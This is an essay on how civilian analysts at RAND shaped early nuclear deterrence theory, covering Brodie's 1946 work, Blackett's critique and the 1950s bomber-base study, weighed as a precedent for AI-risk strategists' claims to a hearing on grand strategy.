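# Civilian outsiders in early nuclear strategy at RAND as a precedent for AI-risk strategists

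## How civilians came to nuclear strategy, and the argument drawn from it for AI

Between the mid-1940s and the early 1960s, a small group of American civilians worked out much of the theory of nuclear deterrence, which is about preventing an attack by threatening the attacker with losses greater than its gains. None of them had made a career in the armed forces. Many worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, funded mainly by the US Air Force. Several later took their ideas into the Pentagon, and much of their vocabulary is still in use.

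People now also use this history in arguments about artificial intelligence. The AI-risk community consists of researchers, forecasters and advocates whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Some members, here called AI-risk strategists, propose what states should do about the technology, including how to threaten or reassure rivals. These are questions of grand strategy, meaning how a state uses all its military, economic and diplomatic means for its long-term security. Professional strategists, people who trained or worked in military planning, defence policy or security studies, have traditionally handled them. An AI-risk strategist without that background can cite RAND as proof that outsiders sometimes see what the profession has missed, while a critic can cite it as proof that clever outsiders make serious mistakes.

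### From submarines to Project RAND

Civilian scientists gained influence with military commanders during the Second World War. Armed forces had acquired radar, long-range bombers and better depth charges before anyone knew how best to use them, so first the British and then the Americans asked scientists to work on the problem. In the new field of operations research, scientists collected data from recent combat operations, found a theory that fitted the data, and used it to predict the effects of a change in tactics.

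American Heritage's *Scientists At War* tells how this worked against German submarines. When the physicist P.M.S. Blackett joined the British coastal command in the spring of 1941, its aircraft were damaging few of the submarines they attacked. Crews set their depth charges to explode at 100 feet, because a submarine had about two minutes' warning on average and could dive that far in the time. The combat records confirmed the average. But once a submarine had reached 100 feet the pilot could no longer tell where it was, so he missed it at any setting. The ones he could still hit were those he had surprised, at about 25 feet, and his charges were going off far below them. Blackett's group recommended a setting of 25 feet, and the results were so good that captured German crews thought the British had a new explosive. (Blackett had been a naval officer in the First World War, so he was less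 of an outsider than he looks.)

He could find the error because he had a long record of attacks to study, and he could test his correction against the next attacks. Nobody who wrote about nuclear war would have either advantage.

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, expected a future of intercontinental missiles and feared that his scientists would return to universities and industry in peacetime. At a lunch at Hamilton Field, near San Francisco, on 1 October 1945, he pledged $10 million of leftover wartime research money to the Douglas Aircraft Company to house a group of civilians who would advise on future weapons. A university could not have handled the secrets, and civil service pay was too low. The project began in December 1945 according to *RAND Corporation*, a history from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, but in 1946 according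 to RAND's *Our History*. Hounshell (1997), in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, writes that it was running as a separate division of Douglas by March 1946. Its first report, that May, was a design for an artificial satellite.

The arrangement with Douglas lasted two years. Douglas's managers came to think that housing the Air Force's privileged adviser hurt their chances of selling it aircraft, and the researchers disliked working inside a manufacturer. On 14 May 1948 RAND became an independent nonprofit corporation, with an interest-free loan from the Ford Foundation, and the Air Force contract moved to the new corporation on 1 November.

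Strategy was a small part of what RAND did. According to Hounshell, the Missiles Department received 29 per cent of research money in the first half of 1949, as much as Mathematics (12), Social Science (11) and Economics (6) combined. He also complains that historians have described all of RAND from one famous study of bomber bases, which he likens to describing an elephant from its tail.

RAND's staff guarded their independence. *Early RAND* (Digby 2001) collects the memories of former employees. One of them, Ed Barlow, recalled that RAND's first president, Frank Collbohm, thought the Air Force should not tell RAND what to study, when to finish or what to conclude. But Collbohm also wanted the Air Force to be RAND's only client, and the staff understood that they would not discuss their findings outside Air Force circles. When the Secretary of the Air Force tried to tighten control over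 RAND in the early 1960s, Collbohm answered that the only alternative to RAND's terms was to close it, and the Air Force gave way.

A study of the hydrogen bomb shows how these people worked. Late in 1951 the RAND physicist Ernst Plesset learned from friends in the weapons programme, chiefly Edward Teller, that the bomb looked feasible. He recruited the economist Charles Hitch, the missile engineer James Lipp and the political scientist Bernard Brodie. They drew circles of destruction to scale and laid them over maps. According to American Heritage, they found that 55 bombs of 20 megatons each would destroy the fifty largest Soviet cities and kill 35 million people. Attacks they designed to hit industry and spare people would still have killed ten or eleven million. Lipp left the project after three weeks because he could not bear it. By March 1952 Plesset was briefing the secretaries of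 defence and state.

The RAND civilians were outsiders to the military profession but insiders in nearly every other respect, with security clearances, a paying client and meetings with cabinet members. Someone who writes about AI strategy from a think tank or a blog, without access to classified intelligence, is an outsider in a way that Brodie was not in 1952.

### Two methods and their early failures

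RAND's founders hoped to build a complete science of warfare through systems analysis, in which researchers compare whole military systems, such as alternative bomber fleets with their bases and tankers, by cost and effect under stated assumptions about the enemy. Systems analysis grew out of operations research but differed greatly from it, because the weapons often did not exist yet and nobody had fought the war.

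Edwin Paxson's team made the first big attempt, comparing more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs to find which would do the most damage per dollar in a single strike on the Soviet Union. They concluded that a huge fleet of cheap, old-fashioned aircraft would be best. Air Force officers, most of them pilots who wanted a faster bomber, hated the result. They also had a sound reason to reject it, because the team had ignored how little fissile material the United States had for making bombs. Hounshell calls the study a debacle. A second large study, on air defence, also failed to produce a usable general method.

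RAND's researchers called the underlying difficulty the specification problem. Before an analyst can find the best system, someone has to define "best", and in a nuclear war that is most of the difficulty. Hitch's remedy was to take on smaller problems with clearer objectives, such as where to base the bombers. These smaller studies established RAND's reputation.

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The mathematician John von Neumann founded it in 1928 and, with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, published the standard treatise in 1944. Its central early result covers two players where one's gain is exactly the other's loss. Let E(p, q) be the first player's expected gain when the players pick among their options with probabilities p and q. Von Neumann proved that

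max over p of min over q of E(p, q) = min over q of max over p of E(p, q).

The most the first player can guarantee himself equals the least the second player can hold him to. Each player therefore has a strategy that is safe whatever the other does.

The United States and the Soviet Union were not playing a zero-sum game, because a nuclear war could leave both worse off. An arms race looks more like the prisoners' dilemma, in which each side does better by building weapons whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither built. When a game involved shared losses, several moves and players who learned, RAND's theorists could not formalise it well enough to give advice. Hitch found game theory "quite disappointing" for RAND's purposes. Everyone who worked there kept the habit of asking what the opponent would do in reply, but mathematicians did not derive nuclear strategy from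 theorems.

### Who the strategists were

Betts (1997), in *Should Strategic Studies Survive?*, a political scientist's history of the field, sorts the RAND group by discipline. Brodie, William Kaufmann and Alexander George were political scientists who knew history, and most of the others were mathematicians, physicists or economists. The best-known figures had these backgrounds:

| Name | Training | Other experience |
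|---|---|---|
| Bernard Brodie | Political science | Books on naval strategy; wartime naval officer; taught at Yale |
| William Kaufmann | Political science and history | Wrote on deterrence at Princeton |
| Albert Wohlstetter | Mathematical logic | Wartime industry |
| Herman Kahn | Physics | Research on the effects of nuclear bombs |
| Thomas Schelling | Economics | US aid programme for postwar Europe |
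| Charles Hitch | Economics | Assessed bomb damage in Britain during the war |
| Daniel Ellsberg | Economics | Three years as a Marine Corps officer |
| John von Neumann | Mathematics | Wartime atomic bomb project; part-time RAND consultant from December 1947 |

Brodie fits the popular story of the outsider worst. He had studied naval strategy for years before the bomb existed, and he published his founding work on deterrence in 1946, five years before he moved to RAND. He was a civilian, but he was about as close to an expert on strategy as an American university then had. Betts notes that historians were the only scholars who had paid the subject much attention. So the first of these civilians to work on nuclear strategy was applying a field he already knew well to a new weapon. Wohlstetter and Kahn, who came to strategy from logic and physics, are closer to what people have in mind when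 they compare RAND with the AI-risk community.

### The vocabulary

Suppose two hostile countries each have 100 bombers, and one considers a first strike, an attack meant to destroy the other's nuclear forces before they can take off. If the victim would still have five bombers able to reach the attacker's cities, and the attacker is unwilling to lose five cities, the victim has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a first strike. This can deter the attack. If none of the victim's bombers would survive, the original 100 do little to deter an attack and may even invite one.

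Counterforce means aiming nuclear weapons at the enemy's military forces rather than its cities. It appeals to planners because it might spare civilians and limit the enemy's retaliation. It also frightens the other side, because weapons that can destroy its bombers are what a first strike requires. Strategic stability means that neither side would gain by striking first, even in a crisis.

### The argument from precedent

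The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is already common. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found, among much else, calls for new strategic thinking on the scale that the bomb demanded. At West Point, Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* calls the parallel imperfect but partly useful, for much the same reason: the bomb forced strategists to rethink nearly all their core assumptions. Those are calls for new ideas. To turn them into a case for particular people takes a few more steps:

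1. Nuclear weapons were new in kind, and existing military doctrine did not cover them.
2. No soldier had experience of a war in which both sides used them.
3. Civilians with analytical skill and no military career supplied much of the missing theory.
4. Advanced AI is new in the same way, and no professional strategist has experience of a contest over it.
5. Therefore technically informed members of the AI-risk community deserve a hearing on grand strategy.

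The claim about experience is the strongest, if read narrowly. Betts also says that the military profession learns mainly from experience, which it lacked for nuclear war, and that Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not show what happens when the victim can retaliate. Alain Enthoven, a young RAND economist who went to the Pentagon, told an officer, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." That made them equally inexperienced, but it gives no reason to think that Enthoven knew more. Generals did know things that bore on nuclear war, such as how often bombers break down and how orders go astray. Betts reports that later research on command and control contradicted much of the accepted theory of nuclear stability on such practical grounds. He names a book by Bruce Blair, a former Air Force missile launch officer, as the definitive work.

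Civilians did fill the gap, in the sense that they did most of the strategic writing of the 1950s, but the reason is less clear. The argument's explanation is their analytical skill. Brodie, writing in 1949, also blamed the military's hierarchy and its fondness for maxims, and Betts adds that officers usually wait until they retire to contradict their own service's doctrine. On that account, the civilians' advantage was partly that they were free to say unwelcome things. If so, a government deciding whether to listen to an AI-risk strategist should ask who pays him and which conclusions he is not free to reach, as well as how clever he is.

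The likeness between AI and the bomb is the most open to dispute. Hatz lists the usual objections: AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies develop much of it, and experts disagree about the danger. Most of these are reasons not to copy nuclear treaties or inspection agencies. They weaken the argument here less, because it requires only that AI has made existing strategic experience a poor guide. But if contests over AI turn out to resemble older contests over trade, espionage or industrial technology, then the professionals already have a great deal of relevant experience, and there is a much smaller gap for anyone else to fill.

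### The same history as a warning

A critic can start from the same lack of experience and arrive somewhere else:

1. With no nuclear war to learn from, the civilians reasoned from assumptions that events seldom corrected.
2. Some of those assumptions were badly wrong, and RAND's secrecy, confidence and sense of mission helped the errors to last.
3. When civilians applied their methods in government, they overruled people who knew things that the methods left out.
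4. The AI-risk community resembles RAND in these respects.
5. Therefore governments should distrust its strategic advice, however good its technical knowledge.

Brodie, one of the field's founders, had urged strategists in 1949 to model themselves on economists. Betts reports that by the time Brodie left RAND in 1966, he was complaining of the "astonishing lack of political sense" among the economists who had become eminent in the field, and of how little diplomatic and military history they knew. Critics also blamed the field for the Vietnam War. Betts accepts that its scholars had given most of their attention to the least likely kind of war, but he points out that practitioners, not academic theorists, produced most of the theory of counterinsurgency. So Vietnam is weaker evidence against the civilians' deterrence theory than against their judgement about which kinds of war to study.

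*Are you really in a race?*, an essay addressed to the AI-risk community, draws on Ellsberg's memoir to compare that community with the RAND strategists. It describes two races that Americans wrongly believed they were in. One was the wartime race to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which decided in 1942 against a project on the American scale. The other came from the missile gap, the mistaken belief of 1957 to 1961 that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range missiles. Ellsberg remembered seventy-hour weeks, blunt argument and a conviction that he and his colleagues were saving the world. He and Enthoven, both in their late twenties, did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they did not expect to live to collect. According to the essay, some people who work on AI risk say the same about their own pensions.

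The urgency that AI-risk strategists share with the early nuclear strategists is weak evidence that they share their errors. The scientists of the wartime atomic bomb project felt the same urgency, and they were right about the physics, though wrong about how close Germany was to a bomb. The resemblance does suggest a specific danger, that able people who believe time is short stop checking whether the opponent is really doing what they fear. The essay advises outsiders to find out whether a race exists before joining one, to be wary of secrecy, and not to give up their power as experts too easily. It does not conclude that they should keep quiet.

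### Standing, deference and four tests

Distinguishing standing from deference resolves much of the disagreement over what AI-risk strategists deserve. Standing is a claim to be heard and weighed, so an official who reads an outsider's proposal, checks its reasoning and rejects it has granted standing in full. Deference goes further and means accepting a conclusion because of who reached it, without being able to check it.

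Giving outsiders a hearing and deferring to them require different evidence. A hearing takes little effort, so it can be worthwhile even if most of a group's ideas are bad, provided that a few are good and would not have come from the professionals. Deference makes sense only if the outsiders are right more often than the professionals on the questions where they disagree. A list of RAND's successes could establish the case for a hearing, but the case for deference also requires a list of its failures and a record of how soldiers and officials did on the same questions.

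*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, an interview with two sceptics of the idea that AI will upset the nuclear balance, includes a recommendation for more dialogue between AI researchers and nuclear deterrence experts, who rarely speak to each other at present.

"RAND was right" is too vague to test, so each case needs four separate questions.

- Was the claim correct? For a forecast, compare it with what happened. For a piece of theory, ask whether the conclusion follows and whether its assumptions about the enemy were true.
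- Was it original? If officers or officials already held the view, the civilians may have helped by putting it clearly, but the case says little about what outsiders can see that professionals cannot.
- Did anyone with power adopt it? Forces, war plans and budgets count for more here than speeches, because officials often borrowed the civilians' language while the military's plans stayed as they were.
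- Was the result beneficial? This means better than what would probably have happened without it.

The answers can differ within a single case. Blackett's work on depth charges passes on all four questions. Paxson's bomber study was original but wrong on the substance, and it was probably lucky that the Air Force refused to adopt it. The worst combination is a false claim that gets adopted, and this is the one RAND's critics have in mind.

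Benefit is the hardest to judge. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war, and the civilians' admirers give deterrence theory some of the credit. But there was only one Cold War, and caution, luck or fear of the bomb might have kept the peace without any theory. The evidence can show that a recommendation made bombers harder to destroy or a crisis easier to manage, but not that it prevented a war.

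## Bernard Brodie and the first theory of nuclear deterrence, 1945–1949

Bernard Brodie was a 35-year-old naval theorist at Yale when the first atomic bomb fell on Hiroshima. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*, he set aside sea power within days to work on the new weapon. He circulated a memorandum before the end of 1945, then expanded it into two chapters of a book with four Yale colleagues. That book, *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), gave the first careful public account of how nuclear deterrence might work. General Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, had a copy of the February 1946 draft before the book was published.

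### From one bomb to retaliation

Brodie began with the physical damage an atomic bomb could do, which two explosions had already demonstrated. The Hiroshima bomb had flattened about four square miles. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bombs, estimated that the Nagasaki bomb could have destroyed ten. New York covered 365 square miles, but Brodie thought that ten well-placed bombs would stop it from functioning as a city, and that one would be enough for a small city.

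Brodie used an example from the Second World War to argue that defence against atomic bombs would fail. On 28 August 1944, London's defenders had their best day against the German V-1 flying bomb, shooting down 97 of the 101 that approached England. If the other four had carried atomic explosives, Londoners would not have considered the defence a success. Defences against ordinary bombs work by reducing an attack to a level the city can withstand, but no city can withstand even a few atomic bombs.

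Brodie asked readers to imagine 3,000 bombers, each carrying one atomic bomb, flying separately towards the 92 American cities of 100,000 people or more, defended by 9,000 fighters. If the fighters shot down nine in every ten bombers, which he elsewhere treats as a highly efficient defence, 300 would still get through, more than three for each city. Distance would not help much either. An attacker willing to sacrifice the plane and its crew could fly one way, and in November 1945 a B-29 had flown almost 8,200 miles nonstop from Guam to Washington.

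Brodie next argued that if 2,000 bombs were enough to destroy either country's economy, a country with 6,000 would have little advantage over one with 2,000. This argument from diminishing returns requires no knowledge of physics or military history, but it assumes that the bombs would be used on cities. Brodie expected them to be too scarce to use on anything else. If the stronger side could use its extra 4,000 bombs to destroy the weaker side's bombers on the ground, superiority would matter a great deal.

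All of this seems to favour the attacker, and Oppenheimer had called the bomb a weapon for aggressors, with surprise and terror built into it. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, answered that this was true only if the aggressor had no need to fear retaliation, since destroying the enemy's cities a few hours before losing its own would gain the aggressor little.

A line of algebra, which Brodie did not use, makes the reasoning plain. Let G be what the attacker hopes to gain, L what he would lose if the victim struck back, and p the probability, in his own estimate, that the victim will. Attacking is a bad bet when

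p × L > G.

Atomic bombs make the attacker's loss from retaliation (L) so large that even a small probability of retaliation (p) can deter an attack. Brodie therefore wrote that retaliation did not have to be certain, and that whether the attacker expected it mattered more than whether it would actually happen. He admitted that a madman might not make this calculation, but hoped that the madman's generals would.

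In a passage people still quote, Brodie concluded that the military had until then existed chiefly to win wars, but that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". He argued that the first requirement of American security was a guaranteed ability to retaliate after an attack.

Brodie argued that the bombs and their carriers should be spread over many large reservations, underground as far as possible, with their own communications. Their commander should have the authority to fire back once he was certain that atomic bombs were hitting the country, because his superiors might already be dead. A fleet hidden in the open ocean would also help, since no enemy could plot it on a map. The rest of the armed forces would have to fight with whatever men and equipment they had on the first day, and Brodie called planning for a slow expansion after war broke out "pre-atomic thinking".

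Brodie did not expect the bomb to stop every kind of aggression. Hitler had made bloodless gains by exploiting other governments' horror of war, and a future blackmailer could do the same with atomic weapons. William Fox, who wrote the last chapter of *The Absolute Weapon*, wanted to rely solely on retaliation for an interim period only. After that, each great power might keep a few bombs. No power would have enough to defeat a major rival, but the others together would have enough to punish whoever attacked first.

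### How well the argument lasted

Brodie's arguments from the study of war held up better than some of his physics. He knew that a bomb's radius of destruction grows only with the cube root of its energy, so a ten-mile radius would take some 600 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. He thought an enormous increase in power was conceivable but saw no reason to expect one, soon or later. In November 1952 the United States exploded a hydrogen device of about ten megatons, roughly 500 times the 20,000 tons of TNT he had assumed for the early bombs.

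Brodie's technical information came mostly from newspapers, scientists' public statements and the Smyth Report, the government's published history of the bomb project. Physicists on that project had been discussing a hydrogen bomb since 1942, but in secret, so he could not have found this out by reasoning harder. The mistake happened to strengthen his conclusion, because a bigger bomb makes L larger, but an outsider cannot count on errors of that kind.

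Brodie also expected other countries to be able to produce bombs in quantity within five to ten years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, three and a half years after the draft. Arms Control Wonk's *Brodie at the Beginning* (2014) acknowledges that he got some predictions wrong but says nobody was more prescient about the nuclear future.

In a footnote, Brodie credited the point about surprise and retaliation to Jacob Viner, the economist who had supervised his doctorate. Brodie's own contribution was to work out what the idea implied for the size, location and command of the forces.

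The most bitter early opposition came from people who believed that only a world government could control the bomb. Zellen (2015) recounts in *Bernard Brodie and the Bomb* that they resisted publication of Brodie's paper, and that Robert Hutchins, president of the University of Chicago, wrote a hostile review of Brodie's book in the *New York Times*.

### What soldiers and Europeans were thinking

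Brodie used several senior officers as foils, and on the points he chose he usually had the better of them.

| Who | What he argued | Brodie's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Officers of the Army Air Forces, in the press | Two days of ordinary bombing could have done the damage at Hiroshima | The 500 bombers needed for that could, with atomic bombs, destroy 500 Hiroshimas |
| Admiral Chester Nimitz | Nobody had yet built a weapon that others could not counter | Most counters only blunt a weapon: submarines sank 23 million tons of shipping in spite of depth charges |
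| General Henry Arnold | Each bomb cost so much that nearly every one had to reach its target, so the attacker needed air superiority | The cost would fall to about $1 million, and a country with 5,000 bombs that needed 500 hits could afford nine misses for each |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the bomb project | The bomb was a problem for our grandchildren | Other countries could have it in five to ten years |

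This table is not a fair basis for judging the whole profession. In his November 1945 report, which Brodie praised for its breadth of vision, Arnold also warned potential aggressors to expect an immediate and devastating atomic reply to any attack on the United States. He understood deterrence by retaliation, though, as Brodie complained, he still assumed that the air force could expand after the war began. Another study, apparently by a military planner, argued that planning should start from what the nation hoped to achieve in the post-war world and work backwards to campaigns and mobilisation. A page of that study survives with Eisenhower's copy of the draft by Brodie and his colleagues.

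The British proposed deterrence by atomic retaliation before Brodie did. In mid-1945, before Hiroshima, a committee of scientists under Sir Henry Tizard told the chiefs of staff that the only answer they could see to an atomic bomb was to be ready to use one in return, and that an aggressor who knew this might be deterred. In October the chiefs of staff advised the prime minister, Clement Attlee, that having the means to retaliate would probably be the best defence. The idea had a precedent between the wars, when British airmen had hoped that a bomber force would deter attack by threatening reprisals.

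Other Europeans made their arguments in public. E. L. Woodward, a historian at Oxford, proposed in 1946 that states with the bomb bind themselves to retaliate automatically against anyone who used it without the UN Security Council's agreement. Fox took up the idea. Basil Liddell Hart, a former army captain who had become Britain's best-known military writer, argued in *The Revolution in Warfare* (1946) that unlimited war between two atomic powers would be suicide for both, so states would have to relearn how to limit their wars.

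The retired French admiral Raoul Castex suggested in October 1945 that the bomb might let a small nation hold off a large one. Brodie considered a similar argument and doubted it, because a small country that a neighbour could overrun in days would not dare to use its bombs. He expected such countries to surrender, as Denmark did when Germany invaded in 1940. Pierre Gallois, a French air force officer, argued the opposite in the 1950s. France built a nuclear force on much the same reasoning, but no invasion has tested whether Brodie or Gallois was right.

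Several military men had the central idea of deterrence in 1945, and some had it first, so it is false that they had nothing to offer that year. They had less to say about what would be left to retaliate with after a nuclear attack. Brodie, who had no service to defend and no war plan to write, made that question the centre of the subject.

### Strategy as a science

By 1949 Brodie's complaint had broadened. He argued in "Strategy as a Science", an essay in the journal *World Politics*, that officers had no method for testing whether their doctrines were true. Mahnken and Maiolo (2008), who reprint the essay in their reader *Strategic Studies*, summarise him as saying that strategic thought rarely went beyond applying the supposedly permanent principles of war, and that such slogans had wasted resources and opportunities in the Second World War. Brodie noticed that one principle on a recent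 Canadian list largely repeated two of the others.

Brodie took an example from the Battle of Leyte Gulf in October 1944. In every earlier major action of the Pacific war, the main Japanese force had been with the carriers, so Admiral William Halsey assumed that it was again. He took his six modern battleships with him to pursue what turned out to be a decoy. Brodie thought that if Halsey had left them off San Bernardino Strait, they would almost certainly have sunk the main Japanese fleet. The navy would then have drawn a quite different lesson about the value of battleships from an equally special case.

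Such errors were hard to correct because an officer's best critics were often his subordinates. Officers also gave Congress exact figures for their "minimum essential requirements", although they had no objective way to work out what they needed.

He proposed economics as the model. Economists also start from common sense, but they turn it into defined concepts and general statements that they can apply and test. The most useful concept for a planner is the value of a little more of something. Suppose a navy divides its budget between battleships and anti-aircraft guns. Write ΔV for the extra military value that an extra sum Δc buys. The budget is well divided when

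ΔV/Δc for battleships = ΔV/Δc for guns.

If the guns have the higher figure, the navy should move money to them. It had badly neglected them before Pearl Harbor. Brodie found little sign that the navy had been willing to give up anything less necessary to pay for more guns, though its spokesmen blamed Congress.

V is difficult to estimate because the value of a gun depends on which war it is for, which RAND's researchers came to call the specification problem. In a footnote, Brodie doubted that game theory, one of the tools RAND would later favour, could be directly and profitably applied to military strategy. Mahnken and Maiolo nevertheless credit his essay with setting the agenda for much early work on nuclear strategy, including its preoccupation with game theory and systems analysis.

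### Blackett's side

Brodie did not think scientific training was enough. In another footnote he wrote that P. M. S. Blackett, the physicist whose work on depth charges had helped found operations research, had conspicuously failed to use proper discrimination in applying past experience to the atomic bomb. Brodie thought the only safeguard was to have more people who could check such work. He cited the physicist Louis Ridenour, who had promptly exposed some of Blackett's fallacies in *Scientific American*.

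Blackett was an odd choice for a cautionary example, because he knew more than Brodie about what bombing had achieved. After his success against submarines, he had moved to the Admiralty, where his group showed that large convoys lost a smaller share of their ships than small ones. In 1942 he told the British government that its forecast of the damage bombing would do to German housing was about six times too high. Post-war surveys found that the error was even larger.

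The British physicist Patrick Blackett published *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy* in 1948, and it appeared in America the next year as *Fear, War, and the Bomb*. He argued that atomic bombs could not quickly defeat a country as large as the Soviet Union and that armies would still decide such a war. His political claims angered many readers. He wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima was less the last military act of the Second World War than the start of a diplomatic war with Russia, and that the Soviet government had good reasons to refuse the American plan for international control of atomic energy.

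The military part of his case used the same physics as Brodie's. If the radius of destruction grows with the cube root of energy, the area grows with the two-thirds power. One explosion of 20,000 tons therefore destroys about as much ground as 740 one-ton charges, well spread out:

20,000^(2/3) ≈ 740.

After the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini, American military analysts put the figure at 800 to 900 tons. The Allies had dropped more than a million tons of bombs on Germany, and German arms production had kept rising until mid-1944.

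Brodie and Blackett differed mainly over how many bombs to assume. Brodie was thinking of thousands on each side. The United States had about 50 in 1948, though its government kept the number secret. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force estimated that the planned atomic offensive would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent and would not by itself bring surrender. The committee agreed with Blackett, who was probably closer to the truth than his critics about a war fought that year. By the late 1950s both sides had hydrogen bombs and the Americans had thousands of weapons, so comparisons with the bombing of Germany were much less convincing. Blackett continued to argue with the strategists, and in 1961 he attacked the civilian analysts.

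### Brodie against the economists

At RAND, Brodie worked among economists who were doing much of what he had asked for, but his own enthusiasm for it cooled. By 1959 he had put art before science in the title of *Strategy As An Art and A Science* (Brodie, 1959). He turned increasingly to Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who treated war as an instrument of politics, and Zellen describes Brodie's part in the project that produced the standard English translation of Clausewitz in 1976.

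Brodie broke openly with his colleagues in "Why Were We So (Strategically) Wrong?", which he published in *Foreign Policy* in 1971 with Vietnam in mind. He respected their work comparing weapons and their costs, but he repeated his old complaint that they were weak in politics and history. It bothered him even more that they did not regard this as a handicap. He held that past wars are the only evidence of how people behave under the stress of war.

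Some of this is unfair. Albert Wohlstetter, the best known of RAND's strategic analysts, did not accept that his kind of work took political aims as given. In RAND's *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design*, he described a method for choosing both ends and means when other governments are likely to oppose them. In *A Tribute to Bernard Brodie and (Incidentally) to RAND* (1979), the economist Thomas Schelling ranked the historian Brodie first among the founders of the profession "in time and in distinction". Brodie had also helped to write the programme he criticised others for following.

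Brodie's real complaint about the economists at RAND was that too few of them had thought hard about relations between great powers. His own work of 1946 is still fairly good evidence for him. He knew how London had coped with the V-1 and how little command of the air had protected American ships off Okinawa. That knowledge helped him more than the physics did, and he got further than many physicists. The idea that held his argument together came from an economist, Viner, but Viner had also thought hard about relations between great powers.

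## The RAND study of bomber bases, 1951–1954

In May 1951 Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics division, offered a problem from the Air Force to Albert Wohlstetter, a part-time consultant. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which held the country's nuclear bombers, was building bases overseas, and the Air Force wanted to know how best to arrange them. Wohlstetter was a 37-year-old mathematical logician from a failing company that had tried to mass-produce houses. The problem first struck him as routine logistics, but he accepted it after thinking about it over a weekend.

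Wohlstetter worked with two economists, Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen, and an aeronautical engineer, Robert Lutz. They tried to calculate whether SAC had the guaranteed ability to retaliate that Brodie had called for. Their final report, usually called R-266, appeared in secret in April 1954. Their work is the strongest case for listening to outsiders on strategy, because they made specific claims, showed their arithmetic and saw the Air Force change its plans.

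### From reach to survival

The B-47, the jet that would make up most of SAC by 1956, could fly about 1,750 nautical miles to a target and return without refuelling. Soviet industrial targets were between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from American bases, so the Air Force planned to fight from bases abroad. In peacetime, about three-quarters of some 1,600 B-47s and RB-47s (the reconnaissance version) would be stationed at 30 fields in the United States, and the rest would be overseas on rotation. When war came, nearly all of them would move to a network of about 70 foreign bases. For fiscal year 1952 alone, Congress voted $3.5 billion for bases at home and abroad.

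The Air Force had a good argument for this plan. General Hoyt Vandenberg, its chief of staff, told senators that a bomber that had to refuel two or three times in the air would fly two or three missions a month instead of 15 or 20. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952) estimated in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* that overseas bases would allow more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period. By their very rough calculation, a B-47 mission from home with a refuelling stop cost about two and a half times as much as one from an overseas base. If speed did not matter, the two systems cost about the same. They declined to choose between the systems yet, partly because they were unsure how vulnerable the overseas bases were.

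Vulnerability decided the matter. A base from which American bombers can easily reach the Soviet Union is usually one that Soviet bombers can easily reach too. In the final report, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, compared bases by four distances:

1. from the base to its targets;
2. from the base to the best places to enter Soviet air defences;
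3. from the base to its supplies in the United States;
4. from the base to the airfields from which the enemy could attack it.

The first two distances favored bases closer to the Soviet Union, and the other two favored bases farther away. No military maxim settled how much of one to give up for another, so the team had to measure the effects of all four in money and surviving aircraft.

### Four ways to base the same bombers

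The team gave each system the same bombers and the same peacetime bases in the United States, so that any difference in the results came from how SAC would use its bases in wartime.

| System | Where bombers operate in wartime | How they reach distant targets | What the team found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced overseas | Close to the Soviet Union | Short flights, with some refuelling | Cost depends heavily on how many bombs the enemy uses |
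| Intermediate overseas | Abroad, but further back | Tanker aircraft | Worst of all: expensive tankers, and the bases are still vulnerable |
| Home bases, air refuelling | United States | Tanker aircraft | Safer on the ground, but tankers consume the budget |
| Home bases, ground refuelling | United States | Short stops at overseas airfields | Cheapest for the same damage, and least affected by a larger enemy attack |

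Extending a bomber's range with tankers was expensive because each extra tanker added less range than the one before. A B-47 with enough tankers to reach a target 3,600 nautical miles away cost three times as much as a B-47 alone, rising to five times as much at 4,200 miles and ten times at 5,200. A refuelling base, by contrast, added about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of the bombers that used it.

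The team then estimated the cost of a summer campaign to destroy 80 per cent of a set of Soviet industrial targets. The campaign would have cost 3.2 times as much with air refuelling as with ground refuelling. Part of the difference came from lost bombers. The air-refuelled force sent fewer bombers at a time to save on tankers, and small raids lose more planes to fighters for each target they destroy.

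Geography widened the gap. Bombers flying straight from the United States would arrive from the north, where the Soviets could mass their fighters. Those that stopped for fuel around the edge of the Soviet Union could also enter from the south at night, when most Soviet fighters would be little use.

Wohlstetter liked to settle doubtful points in favour of the option he expected to lose. In the 1952 comparison, ground-refuelled bombers had to detour to refuel, while air-refuelled ones flew straight and never waited for a tanker. The estimated cost of a mission against Leningrad was still $2.3 million with ground refuelling and $8.6 million with air refuelling. An Air Force officer could dispute many of the inputs without changing which option was cheaper.

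### Counting the survivors

If an attack destroys a share a of N bombers, the number left is

N × (1 − a).

The team estimated that a single mass attack at high altitude, against the defences planned for 1956, could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers, which were mostly B-47s. With adequate warning, crews could fly most of their planes away in time, and the loss would fall below 20 per cent. Both estimates assumed that the Soviet Union committed 120 atomic bombs to destroying SAC. For a force of 1,600, they imply:

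| Condition | Share lost | Aircraft left |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 defences, as planned | 75 to 85 per cent | 240 to 400 |
| Adequate warning | Under 20 per cent | More than 1,280 |

(These totals only show the scale. The 1,600 included reconnaissance aircraft, and about a quarter of the force would have been overseas.)

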